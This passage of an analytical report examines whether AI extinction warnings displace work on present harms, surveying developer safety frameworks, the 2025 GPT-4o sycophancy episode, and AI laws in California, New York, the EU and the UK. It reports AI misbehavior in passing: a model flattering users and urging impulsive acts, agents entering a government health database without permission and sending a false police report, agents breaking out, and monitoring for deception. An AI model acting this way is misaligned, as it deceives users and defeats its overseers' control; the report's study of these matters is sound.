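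Supervisors and concerns about reputation also affect what researchers study. Several junior researchers said that their advisors or institutions discouraged or undervalued work with people. One PhD student was trying to "shoehorn in" such work while making the thesis look like conventional AI research. A theorist feared that colleagues would dismiss her work with people as "woman" research. One interviewee felt that AI safety dominated even at a conference intended to bring the fields together, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

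Disagreement about extinction doesn't seem to be the main cause of the split. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate four risks: lost programming skills, disappearing languages, biased decisions and human extinction. Participants rated biased decisions and extinction as the most serious, with no clear difference between disciplines. Governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent than the others did, which was the only significant disagreement.

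This is encouraging, but the sample was small and probably friendlier than the two fields overall. Most participants came from the mailing list of a conference on both safe and ethical AI, which the fiercest critics on either side have less reason to attend. The interviewees had also volunteered to discuss research, so Bo and colleagues may have missed people who see the least value in such discussions.

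### What an assessor loses and specialization gains

The split causes assessors the most trouble when a remedy for one harm causes another, as filters that remove toxic language can. Silva found several papers showing that such filters, and some methods of training models to behave well, harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These papers appeared as ethics research, even when the harmful measure came from AI safety. An assessor who read only the safety literature could therefore recommend a filter without learning whom it harms. Reading only the ethics literature might lead an assessor to underestimate what the filter prevents.

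Both fields also publish few studies of people or of systems in use. In Silva's sample, 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, while about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in use. Among ethics papers, those last two shares were higher, at about 10% and 5%. Automated measurements can show how often a model gives dangerous advice in a test, but not how many people would follow it. An assessor needs both test results and evidence from people and systems in use to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. An assessor also needs research from both fields when one flaw could cause both present and catastrophic harms, because each field may describe only one kind of harm.

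Some problems get little joint attention because they don't clearly belong to any one field. AI systems that are each safe alone can still fail together, for instance because they share a faulty component or start to collude. Only six of the 163 papers outside disengagement dealt with such failures, although the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident involved a swarm of agents.

Specialization has benefits, however. Tracing a computation through a neural network and earning the trust of people whom an algorithm has harmed take very different skills, and few researchers have time to master both. Separate fields can also work independently, which makes it less likely that everyone shares the same mistake. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that merging the communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, and recommend working together on particular problems instead. Roytburg and Miller suggest a test that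 a model would pass only if it both resisted jailbreaks and treated different groups fairly. Specialists from each field could design their own half, and an assessor could see from the combined result whether a model had improved on one half but become worse on the other.

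## Which harms do AI developers and outside evaluators test for?

Leading AI developers test new models for both catastrophic and present harms, but their rules for catastrophic harms are firmer. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, they decide in advance which abilities would require extra safeguards. They handle most other harms through separate policies and publish little about some, such as energy use and the treatment of data workers. Talk of extinction may have contributed to these gaps, but there is better evidence for other causes, such as commercial interest, fear of bad publicity and the difficulty of finding some harms before people use a product.

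### Thresholds for catastrophe

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four severe risks from the company's most advanced models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and AI that speeds up AI research or slips out of human control. Google deals with each in roughly the same way:

1. Its staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm and set a "critical capability level", the minimum ability a model would need to do so.
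2. Before a new model's first release outside the company, they test how close it comes to that level. They give it tools and extra computing power so that they don't underestimate what other people could do with it.
3. If it comes close, they plan safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or protecting it from theft.
4. They judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

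Google can therefore release a model that reaches a critical level if it considers the safeguards good enough. It also reasons that the release would probably add little risk if a rival model with similar abilities and few safeguards is already public. That makes sense for a single decision, but if every company reasoned this way, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

Google leaves other harms to its general responsibility practices. It also tests its products against its content policies, so it may still test for a harm that the framework omits. But the framework has no level of bias or privacy loss that would trigger the same four steps.

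OpenAI makes a similar division. Its Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds, and the company reports a new model's test results in a document called a system card. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger safeguards and had planned to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first.

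OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers three categories of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026), making it the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a High rating for self-improvement.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes one model in two forms. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic ran an automated check of the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, including deception and willingness to help users misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least ten biology and chemistry tests for an older Anthropic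 model, Claude 4 Opus.

| Developer | Tests for catastrophic risk | Tests for present harms | Abilities with thresholds | What can stop or limit a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons, misaligned behavior | Bias and sensitive content, in reports up to 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in the 2025 assessment of Claude 4 Opus | General users get a version that blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks |
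| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement, misaligned behavior | Self-harm, violence, mental health, emotional reliance, safety of under-18s, false answers | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Inadequate safeguards at a threshold; a failed alignment check, even for internal use; since 2025, by its own promise, problems of behavior such as deception |
| Google | Weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Content that breaks its policies | All of the catastrophic risks it tests for | Risk that Google still considers unacceptable after adding safeguards |

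Developers also run the two kinds of test under different conditions. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested for everyday harms at the model's lowest reasoning setting, which most people use. It tested for dangerous abilities at the highest setting, to find the limit of what the model could do. Both choices are sensible, because common harms depend on typical use, while a catastrophe might take only one determined user. But a good score on one kind of test is weak evidence of how the model would do on the other.

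In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI devotes far more space to alignment than to everyday harms. About ten pages cover harmful requests, safety for under-18s, health and false answers. About fifty pages then cover whether the model follows its developers' intentions and whether people can monitor its reasoning. The material on dangerous abilities starts on page 71. None of the headings in the first nine chapters mentions bias, jobs or energy use. Page counts are a poor measure of effort, though, since a table can summarize months of testing. Some of the alignment tests also matter to ordinary users now, such as one for destructive mistakes in a workplace.

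Outside evaluators who get access to a model before release mostly study catastrophic risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which this access led to a fix. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received the model three weeks before its release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection and did not give users a route to a weapon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has sections on independent testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. People who study bias or unequal performance usually have to wait until a model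 is public, when it is harder to get the developer to change it.

### What developers report about social harms

The most thorough count of tests for present harms is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues searched 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

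Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail each report gave on a subject: 0 if it left the subject out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' evaluations of their own models averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Of the reports that developers published with their models, 8% covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

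The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the difference between developers and outside evaluators. An outside study entered the sample because it evaluated some social impact, so it was likely to score well on that subject, whereas a developer's report entered because it came with a model, and it scored zero for everything it omitted. The scores also cover only what developers publish, so a company that tested thoroughly for bias but kept the results to itself would score zero, as would one that never tested.

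Developers' reporting has become less detailed over time, especially on the environment and bias. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 for the four sampled models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Bias scores fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some of this is noise, because different companies release models in different quarters, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

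Environmental reporting dropped after the third quarter of 2023, soon after the extinction statement, which gives some support to the distraction hypothesis. But fear of extinction is an unlikely reason for Meta's silence about bias, because Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist during those years, dismissed such fears. In ten interviews with people at AI developers, Reuel and colleagues heard other reasons. One person said that companies stay quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

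Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which deal with subjects like biosecurity. Their study therefore can't show whether tests for catastrophe grew at the expense of tests for present harms. Setting their scores beside the Future of Life Institute's list from July 2025 gives a rough comparison for three developers:

| Developer | Biology and chemistry tests | Average score for seven social impacts | Score for bias |
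|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least ten, in high detail | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Google | Moderate detail | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Three companies are too few to show whether tests for catastrophe displace other tests. If they did, developers with more catastrophe tests should have lower social scores. Anthropic and DeepSeek fit this pattern on the overall average, but Google doesn't. The contrast between Anthropic and DeepSeek is also misleading, because much of DeepSeek's lead comes from a score of 1.4 for disclosing financial costs, and Anthropic did slightly better on bias. In addition, the institute's list covers one model from each company, while Reuel and colleagues averaged several releases.

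### How OpenAI missed a flattering model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

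The flattery came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and the model learns to write more like those. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings and making several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, although each change had looked beneficial on its own. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

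OpenAI had several checks before release, and none of them stopped the update:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Results generally looked good, but no release test measured flattery |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
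| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the model |

OpenAI could have caught GPT-4o's flattery by testing for it before release or by heeding its expert testers. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its written rules for its models discouraged flattery, but nobody had created a release test for it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on AI, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. When the expert testers noticed something wrong, OpenAI trusted the good numbers over their impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

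Nothing in this account suggests that work on catastrophic risk interfered with testing for other harms. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that harmed a well-meaning user could pass. OpenAI also tested for deception, a central concern of AI safety, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. If fear of a rogue AI had determined which tests could block a launch, deception would have been an obvious candidate. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and the company has an interest in describing the failure as an honest oversight. But it also admits that it overruled its testers, and such an embarrassing admission makes its account more believable.

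OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. The company took until October 2025, six months after the flattering update, to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania to its standard tests for future models (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It already had tests for suicide and self-harm.

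OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports failures that the company had been missing. In new tests, the 15 August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 51% of the cases on emotional reliance and 27% of those on mental health. The 3 October version scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores don't measure how often the August version failed ordinary users.

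The update clearly helped, but by less than the high test scores alone would suggest. Failures on the mental health test fell by about 90%, but OpenAI estimates that they fell by 65% in difficult real conversations. For emotional reliance, the reductions were about 95% in the test and 80% in real conversations. Neither announcement gave a score below which OpenAI would withhold a model.

Rare harms can still affect many people. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring, each figure would amount to 750,000 people. A trial with few users could easily miss such problems.

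OpenAI has continued to add tests since then. It published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in August 2026. By October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had separate sections on teenagers and mental health, even though it covered a routine update. OpenAI also greatly expanded its tests for misalignment over the same period. At this company, at least, work on the two kinds of harm grew together, although work on everyday harms might have grown faster without the work on misalignment.

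### Why some harms get fewer tests

Some harms are harder to measure than others. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that people know more about how to test for sensitive content than for most other social impacts, and there are few reliable methods for assessing the working conditions of data workers. But difficulty can't explain why companies stopped publishing environmental figures that they had published before. Companies also sometimes assess harms that are hard to measure. In its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, but still used them to decide which scenarios to prioritize. OpenAI built a test even though the mental health experts it consulted agreed with each other on only 71–77% of the answers they judged.

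OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a free, ready-made test that the company developed with more than 80 mental health experts, partly because most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies. If rival developers soon start reporting results on it, the lack of a good test was probably holding them back, but if they ignore it, they probably have other reasons for not testing.

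Commercial interest explains more of the pattern. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Companies test heavily for hateful or explicit content because their business customers fear embarrassment. Companies have much less reason to examine harms to people who aren't their customers, such as moderators or the neighbors of a data center. The flattering model also fits this explanation, since it did well on the measures of what users liked. Researchers could separate commercial interest from the other explanations by checking whether developers start testing for a harm when large customers ask them to, without any new law or better testing method.

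A company that might have to pay for an injury has a reason to look for the danger first, but publishing a bad result may give a future plaintiff evidence. Some gaps in the count by Reuel and colleagues could therefore be tests that companies ran and kept private. Reuel and colleagues suggest safe harbors, which would protect companies that report problems in good faith. Whether developers then released results they already had would help show if the gaps came from fear of lawsuits and bad publicity or from a lack of testing. Laws that require testing would also help, because researchers could compare the harms a new law covers with those it leaves out.

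Other harms appear only when people use a product. A hiring tool's bias depends on who applies and how an employer uses the scores, and no laboratory test can show how many jobs a model will eliminate. Most simple tests consist of short exchanges, but OpenAI has said that its safeguards in long conversations need improvement. If this explanation is right, some gaps will remain however much a developer spends on testing before release. Evaluators could check it by comparing test results with complaints and monitoring after release. OpenAI's two sets of mental health figures allow part of that comparison. The flattering update fits this explanation only partly, because OpenAI's experts had sensed the problem before the public did.

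To show that talk of extinction caused the gaps, researchers would need records of how developers divide staff, computing power and time before a launch. If the distraction hypothesis is right, then after the warnings of 2023 or 2026, companies moved people from tests for bias or privacy to tests for weapons and loss of control, or dropped planned work on present harms to make room. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment whenever the model uses tools, and says that this takes significant computing power. Researchers would need to see the company's budget to know whether the monitoring took resources away from tests for present harms.

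## Have extinction warnings changed which harms the law covers?

Extinction warnings have mostly added to the harms the law covers. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written rules on catastrophic risk from AI, and there is little evidence that these rules have displaced those on present harms. The best example of displacement is a European code of practice that names four large-scale dangers companies must always assess but gives them more discretion over whether to assess discrimination. Rules on present harms have had bigger setbacks, but deregulation, lobbying and security politics explain those better than fear of extinction does.

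### What would count as displacement

Extinction warnings have displaced a rule on present harms if:

1. a government dropped, delayed or weakened the rule;
2. catastrophic risk took its place in the same bill, agenda, budget or agency;
3. the rule would probably have survived without the warnings.

If a government adds a rule on catastrophic risk and no rule on present harms suffers, the result is an addition.

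It is fairly easy to find out whether a rule was weakened, but much harder to know whether it would have survived without the extinction warnings. Successive drafts, official reasons and the order of events all help, though officials can leave out reasons that embarrass them. If a bill was never written because its likely sponsor was working on extinction risk, there is no record of the loss. So even when the warnings seem only to have added to the harms the law covers, they may have displaced work on others.

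### The summit and the executive order of 2023

The chairs' reports in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describe eight roundtables on the first day of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Four were about risks and four were about what to do. Three of the risk roundtables dealt with extreme dangers: misuse of AI for biological attacks or cyberattacks, unpredictable leaps in ability, and loss of control. The fourth covered crime, elections and inequality.

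The loss-of-control group concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there wasn't enough evidence to rule one out for future models. The group on social harms used stronger language, calling AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". A later commentary from the University of Cambridge warned that extreme risks "must not distract from existing challenges" such as bias and hate speech.

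No government dropped a rule on present harms because of this agenda. The group on social harms mainly wanted better use of existing law on privacy, liability and intellectual property. Britain had called the summit to discuss the most advanced models, so the roundtable on social harms might not have happened without the worry about extreme risks.

President Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, required companies to report safety tests of the most powerful models to the government. It also told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by software used in housing and public benefits, so it covered catastrophic risks in addition to present harms. Both sets of protections ended when Trump revoked the order.

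Later US policy looks more like catastrophic risks displacing present harms. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. He also called for tests of advanced models for national security risks. But his motive was his objection to what he calls "woke AI", rather than concern about extinction.

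Congress has done little about either kind of harm. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported in November that Congress had stopped short of regulating AI. The main exception, the Take It Down Act of 2025, addresses a present harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

### California and New York

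California's legislature took up both present and catastrophic harms in the same sessions. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, on catastrophic risk, and Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

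| | Senate Bill 53 | Senate Bill 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content shown to minors |
| Who must comply | Developers of the most powerful models | Companies that run companion chatbots |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, have a plan for suicidal users, remind minors to take breaks |
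| Who can go to court | The state attorney general | People whom a violation has injured |

Neither law could replace the other. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, no single incident would come near the threshold in Senate Bill 53. The chatbot law also gives families a stronger remedy, because they can sue without waiting for an official to act.

Some of California's protections against present harms did fail. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill to limit how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire workers, and another to restrict children's use of chatbots. He thought both were too broad. Two months earlier, a federal judge had struck down two laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with federal protections for online platforms and the other on free-speech grounds. None of these reasons involves catastrophic risk. Newsom may have been less willing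 to sign other AI bills because he had signed a prominent one that autumn. But he approved the companion chatbot bill the same month, so he was still willing to regulate present harms.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. When she signed it, the state already had a law in force that requires operators of AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they aren't talking to a person.

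Both states' laws on catastrophic risk also came out weaker than their sponsors wanted. Senate Bill 53 relies mostly on disclosure and omits the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement. New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, but the final agreement cut the maximum to $3 million. AI companies lobbied against the stronger versions of both laws. They would have had less reason to do so if they had wanted rules on extinction to replace rules on present harms.

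### Which risks Europe's code names

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with present and catastrophic harms mostly in separate chapters. One regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit. Another covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and requires the makers of the most capable ones to assess "systemic risks". European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models to a proposal that already regulated high-risk uses. They did not have to remove anything from the proposal at that stage to add it.

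Competition for places began when independent experts drafted a code that companies could follow to comply with the new chapter. The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- people losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people making important decisions.

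CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies that sign the code must always assess these four risks. They are also expected to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code lists non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and public mental health as examples, but a company can consider one of these and conclude that its model poses no such systemic risk.

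The first draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, from November 2024, named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. In March 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters had put discrimination and privacy on an optional list, even though the AI Act mentions both. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's unusually advanced abilities cause it. Bias is hard to classify as systemic under that reading, because a weak model can be as biased as a powerful one.

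In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), other civil society groups also complained that the draft now included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". They thought this would make the code a poor model for later technical standards. Their fear was reasonable, because by October 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, still hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to the code instead.

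The drafters partly accommodated these critics. The final code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. It also sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents that their models helped to cause: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. So a company that left discrimination off its list of systemic risks could still have to report a serious case of it.

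Of these cases, this one comes closest to displacement. Discrimination lost its guaranteed place on the list of risks, while large-scale dangers kept theirs. It is less certain that extinction warnings were the reason. The AI Act already defined a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced AI abilities, which gave the drafters a legal argument for leaving discrimination out. The four risks that remained also closely match those in Google's voluntary framework. A company could welcome such a list because it required little new work, whatever its executives believed about extinction.

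The code no longer requires these companies to look for bias, but discrimination and data protection law still ban it. In any case, the AI Act's main protections against biased decisions were always in its rules for high-risk uses.

### Why Europe's rules on hiring and credit are late

The EU has postponed those rules. They would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay affects AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Rules for these uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

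The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready, and neither were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, then published one standard in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

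The EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses but not its rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models, which gives the distraction hypothesis some support. Neither set of rules had standards in place, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause that would cover both. The systemic-risk rules have still applied since August 2025.

Timing probably explains most of this difference. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the rules for general-purpose models had already applied for three months, so postponing them would have meant suspending a law in force. The Commission might have avoided the delay by writing its own specifications for high-risk uses in time; the new law lists these among the things that came late. If officials didn't do so because they were too busy with the code on systemic risks, then work on catastrophic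 risk delayed protections for job applicants. Records of how the Commission divided its staff could show whether this happened.

The most prominent warnings came too late to have caused the postponement. The Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke out in July and Coxon resigned in September. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, describes official language about "simplification", "burden reduction" and European competitiveness. She thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

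The same law strengthened some protections. It bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented, along with systems that foreseeably produce either and lack adequate safeguards. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The law also lets more companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Both measures suggest that legislators were still concerned about present harms.

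A shortage of staff could still cause displacement later. The law gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many products built on a company's own general-purpose model, so the same office will supervise both those products and systemic risks. The legislators wrote that it should have enough permanent staff with the right expertise. If it doesn't, its inspectors will have to choose between investigating a chatbot that discriminates and a model that might help someone build a weapon.

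### Britain's institute drops bias

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in a press release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team in the institute would work with the Home Office on matters such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

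Critics and officials disagreed about whether this was a change. A department spokesperson, quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025), said that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, answered that the government had previously promised to tackle a range of social harms through the institute. Birtwistle has the stronger case, because the institute's founding plan in November 2023 listed societal impacts among the subjects of its tests, alongside dangerous abilities and loss of control.

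So bias lost its place, but catastrophic risk was only part of what replaced it. Kyle told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter (UK government, 2025) that the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, and Kyle's examples didn't include extinction by a runaway AI.

The spokesperson did defend the narrower remit by saying the institute should concentrate on "the most serious risks posed by AI". Critics of extinction talk fear this kind of ranking because bias will usually end up near the bottom once officials sort harms by severity. But Kyle's department tied the new name to national security and economic growth, and biased software is less relevant to either than bioweapons are.

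In a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere and mentioned the "fairness innovation challenge", a competition for ways to reduce it. The government offered up to £400,000 when it opened the competition in October 2023, while the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million. That is a large difference in priority, although the £100 million might not have gone to work on bias even if nobody had feared advanced AI.

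### Deregulation, lobbying and security

Governments that wanted less regulation would cut rules on both present and catastrophic harms, whether or not they believed in extinction risk. Trump did this when he revoked Biden's order. In December 2025, he ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and proposed to exempt state child safety laws from a federal override. He considers extinction risk a hoax, so he can hardly have attacked the discrimination law to make room for rules on that risk.

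Companies have also lobbied against both kinds of rule. They pressed for weaker laws on catastrophic risk in California and New York, and European executives wanted to pause the whole AI Act. Where only the rules on present harms were relaxed, the most likely reason is that they would have cost more companies more money. Thousands of employers and banks use software to judge people, while only a few developers make models powerful enough to carry systemic risk.

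Security politics best explains which harms stayed on the agenda in London and Brussels. Weapons, cyberattacks and images of child abuse did, while bias became a lower priority. Ministers find it easier to defend spending on espionage and crime than on discrimination, especially when the American government regards work on bias as political. Extinction warnings may have contributed to this shift indirectly, by persuading governments to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. That would be a form of displacement, but a researcher would need internal papers from around the time of the Bletchley summit to show it.

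### Extinction warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, using the companies' own warnings against them. The nonprofits asked the court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which people more often use against misleading advertising or hidden fees.

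Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs write that "unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" about these dangers.

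The plaintiffs combine these forecasts with past incidents. Their examples from 2026 include AI agents that got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful, from building AI that improves itself to releasing systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs use the hacking, a present harm, to argue that the larger danger is credible.

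The suit directly tests whether companies can warn about a future superintelligence without legal risk. If the judge accepts executives' statements as evidence that they knew their products were dangerous, giving such warnings will expose companies to liability. Companies will avoid that risk for now if the judge dismisses the case because the catastrophe is too speculative.

The plaintiffs also make a legal claim that closely resembles the distraction hypothesis. Swenson reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten. One plaintiff, Heat Initiative, campaigns for children's safety online, so its claim could mean that catastrophic risk has taken time from work on a present harm. But the plaintiffs had a strong reason to make this claim, because a private party can sue under the law only after losing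 money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight an unfair practice. The plaintiffs also blame the diversion on the companies' models, not on the people who warn about them.

A Florida lawsuit over present harms has expanded to cover future models. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI's pause in training came after that request, so the lawsuit may explain it as much as good faith does.

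### The cases compared

| Case | Status in December 2026 | What happened to present harms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK summit, 2023 | Over | One of four risk roundtables; no rule lost | Unclear: nobody knows what ministers would otherwise have discussed |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Covered alongside catastrophic risk, then lost with it | Addition, later undone by deregulation |
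| California's Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Deepfake laws passed in the same session | Unclear: it took up legislators' time, but no lost bill is known |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Chatbot law took effect the same day | Addition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Law on AI companions already in force | Addition |
| EU rules on systemic risk | In effect since August 2025 | Legislators kept the rules on high-risk uses | Addition |
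| List of risks in the EU code | Final since July 2025 | Discrimination lost its guaranteed place | Displacement, in part |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Delayed for hiring, credit and policing; new bans on sexual deepfakes | Unclear: late standards and deregulation are likelier causes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Renamed in February 2025 | Bias left the remit; fraud and child abuse images became priorities | Unclear: security took the place, and catastrophic risk is only part of that |
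| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Filed in November 2026; no ruling reported as of 13 November | Consumer law unchanged; plaintiffs say they diverted resources | Addition, if the court accepts the argument |

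## Do present and catastrophic harms share causes?

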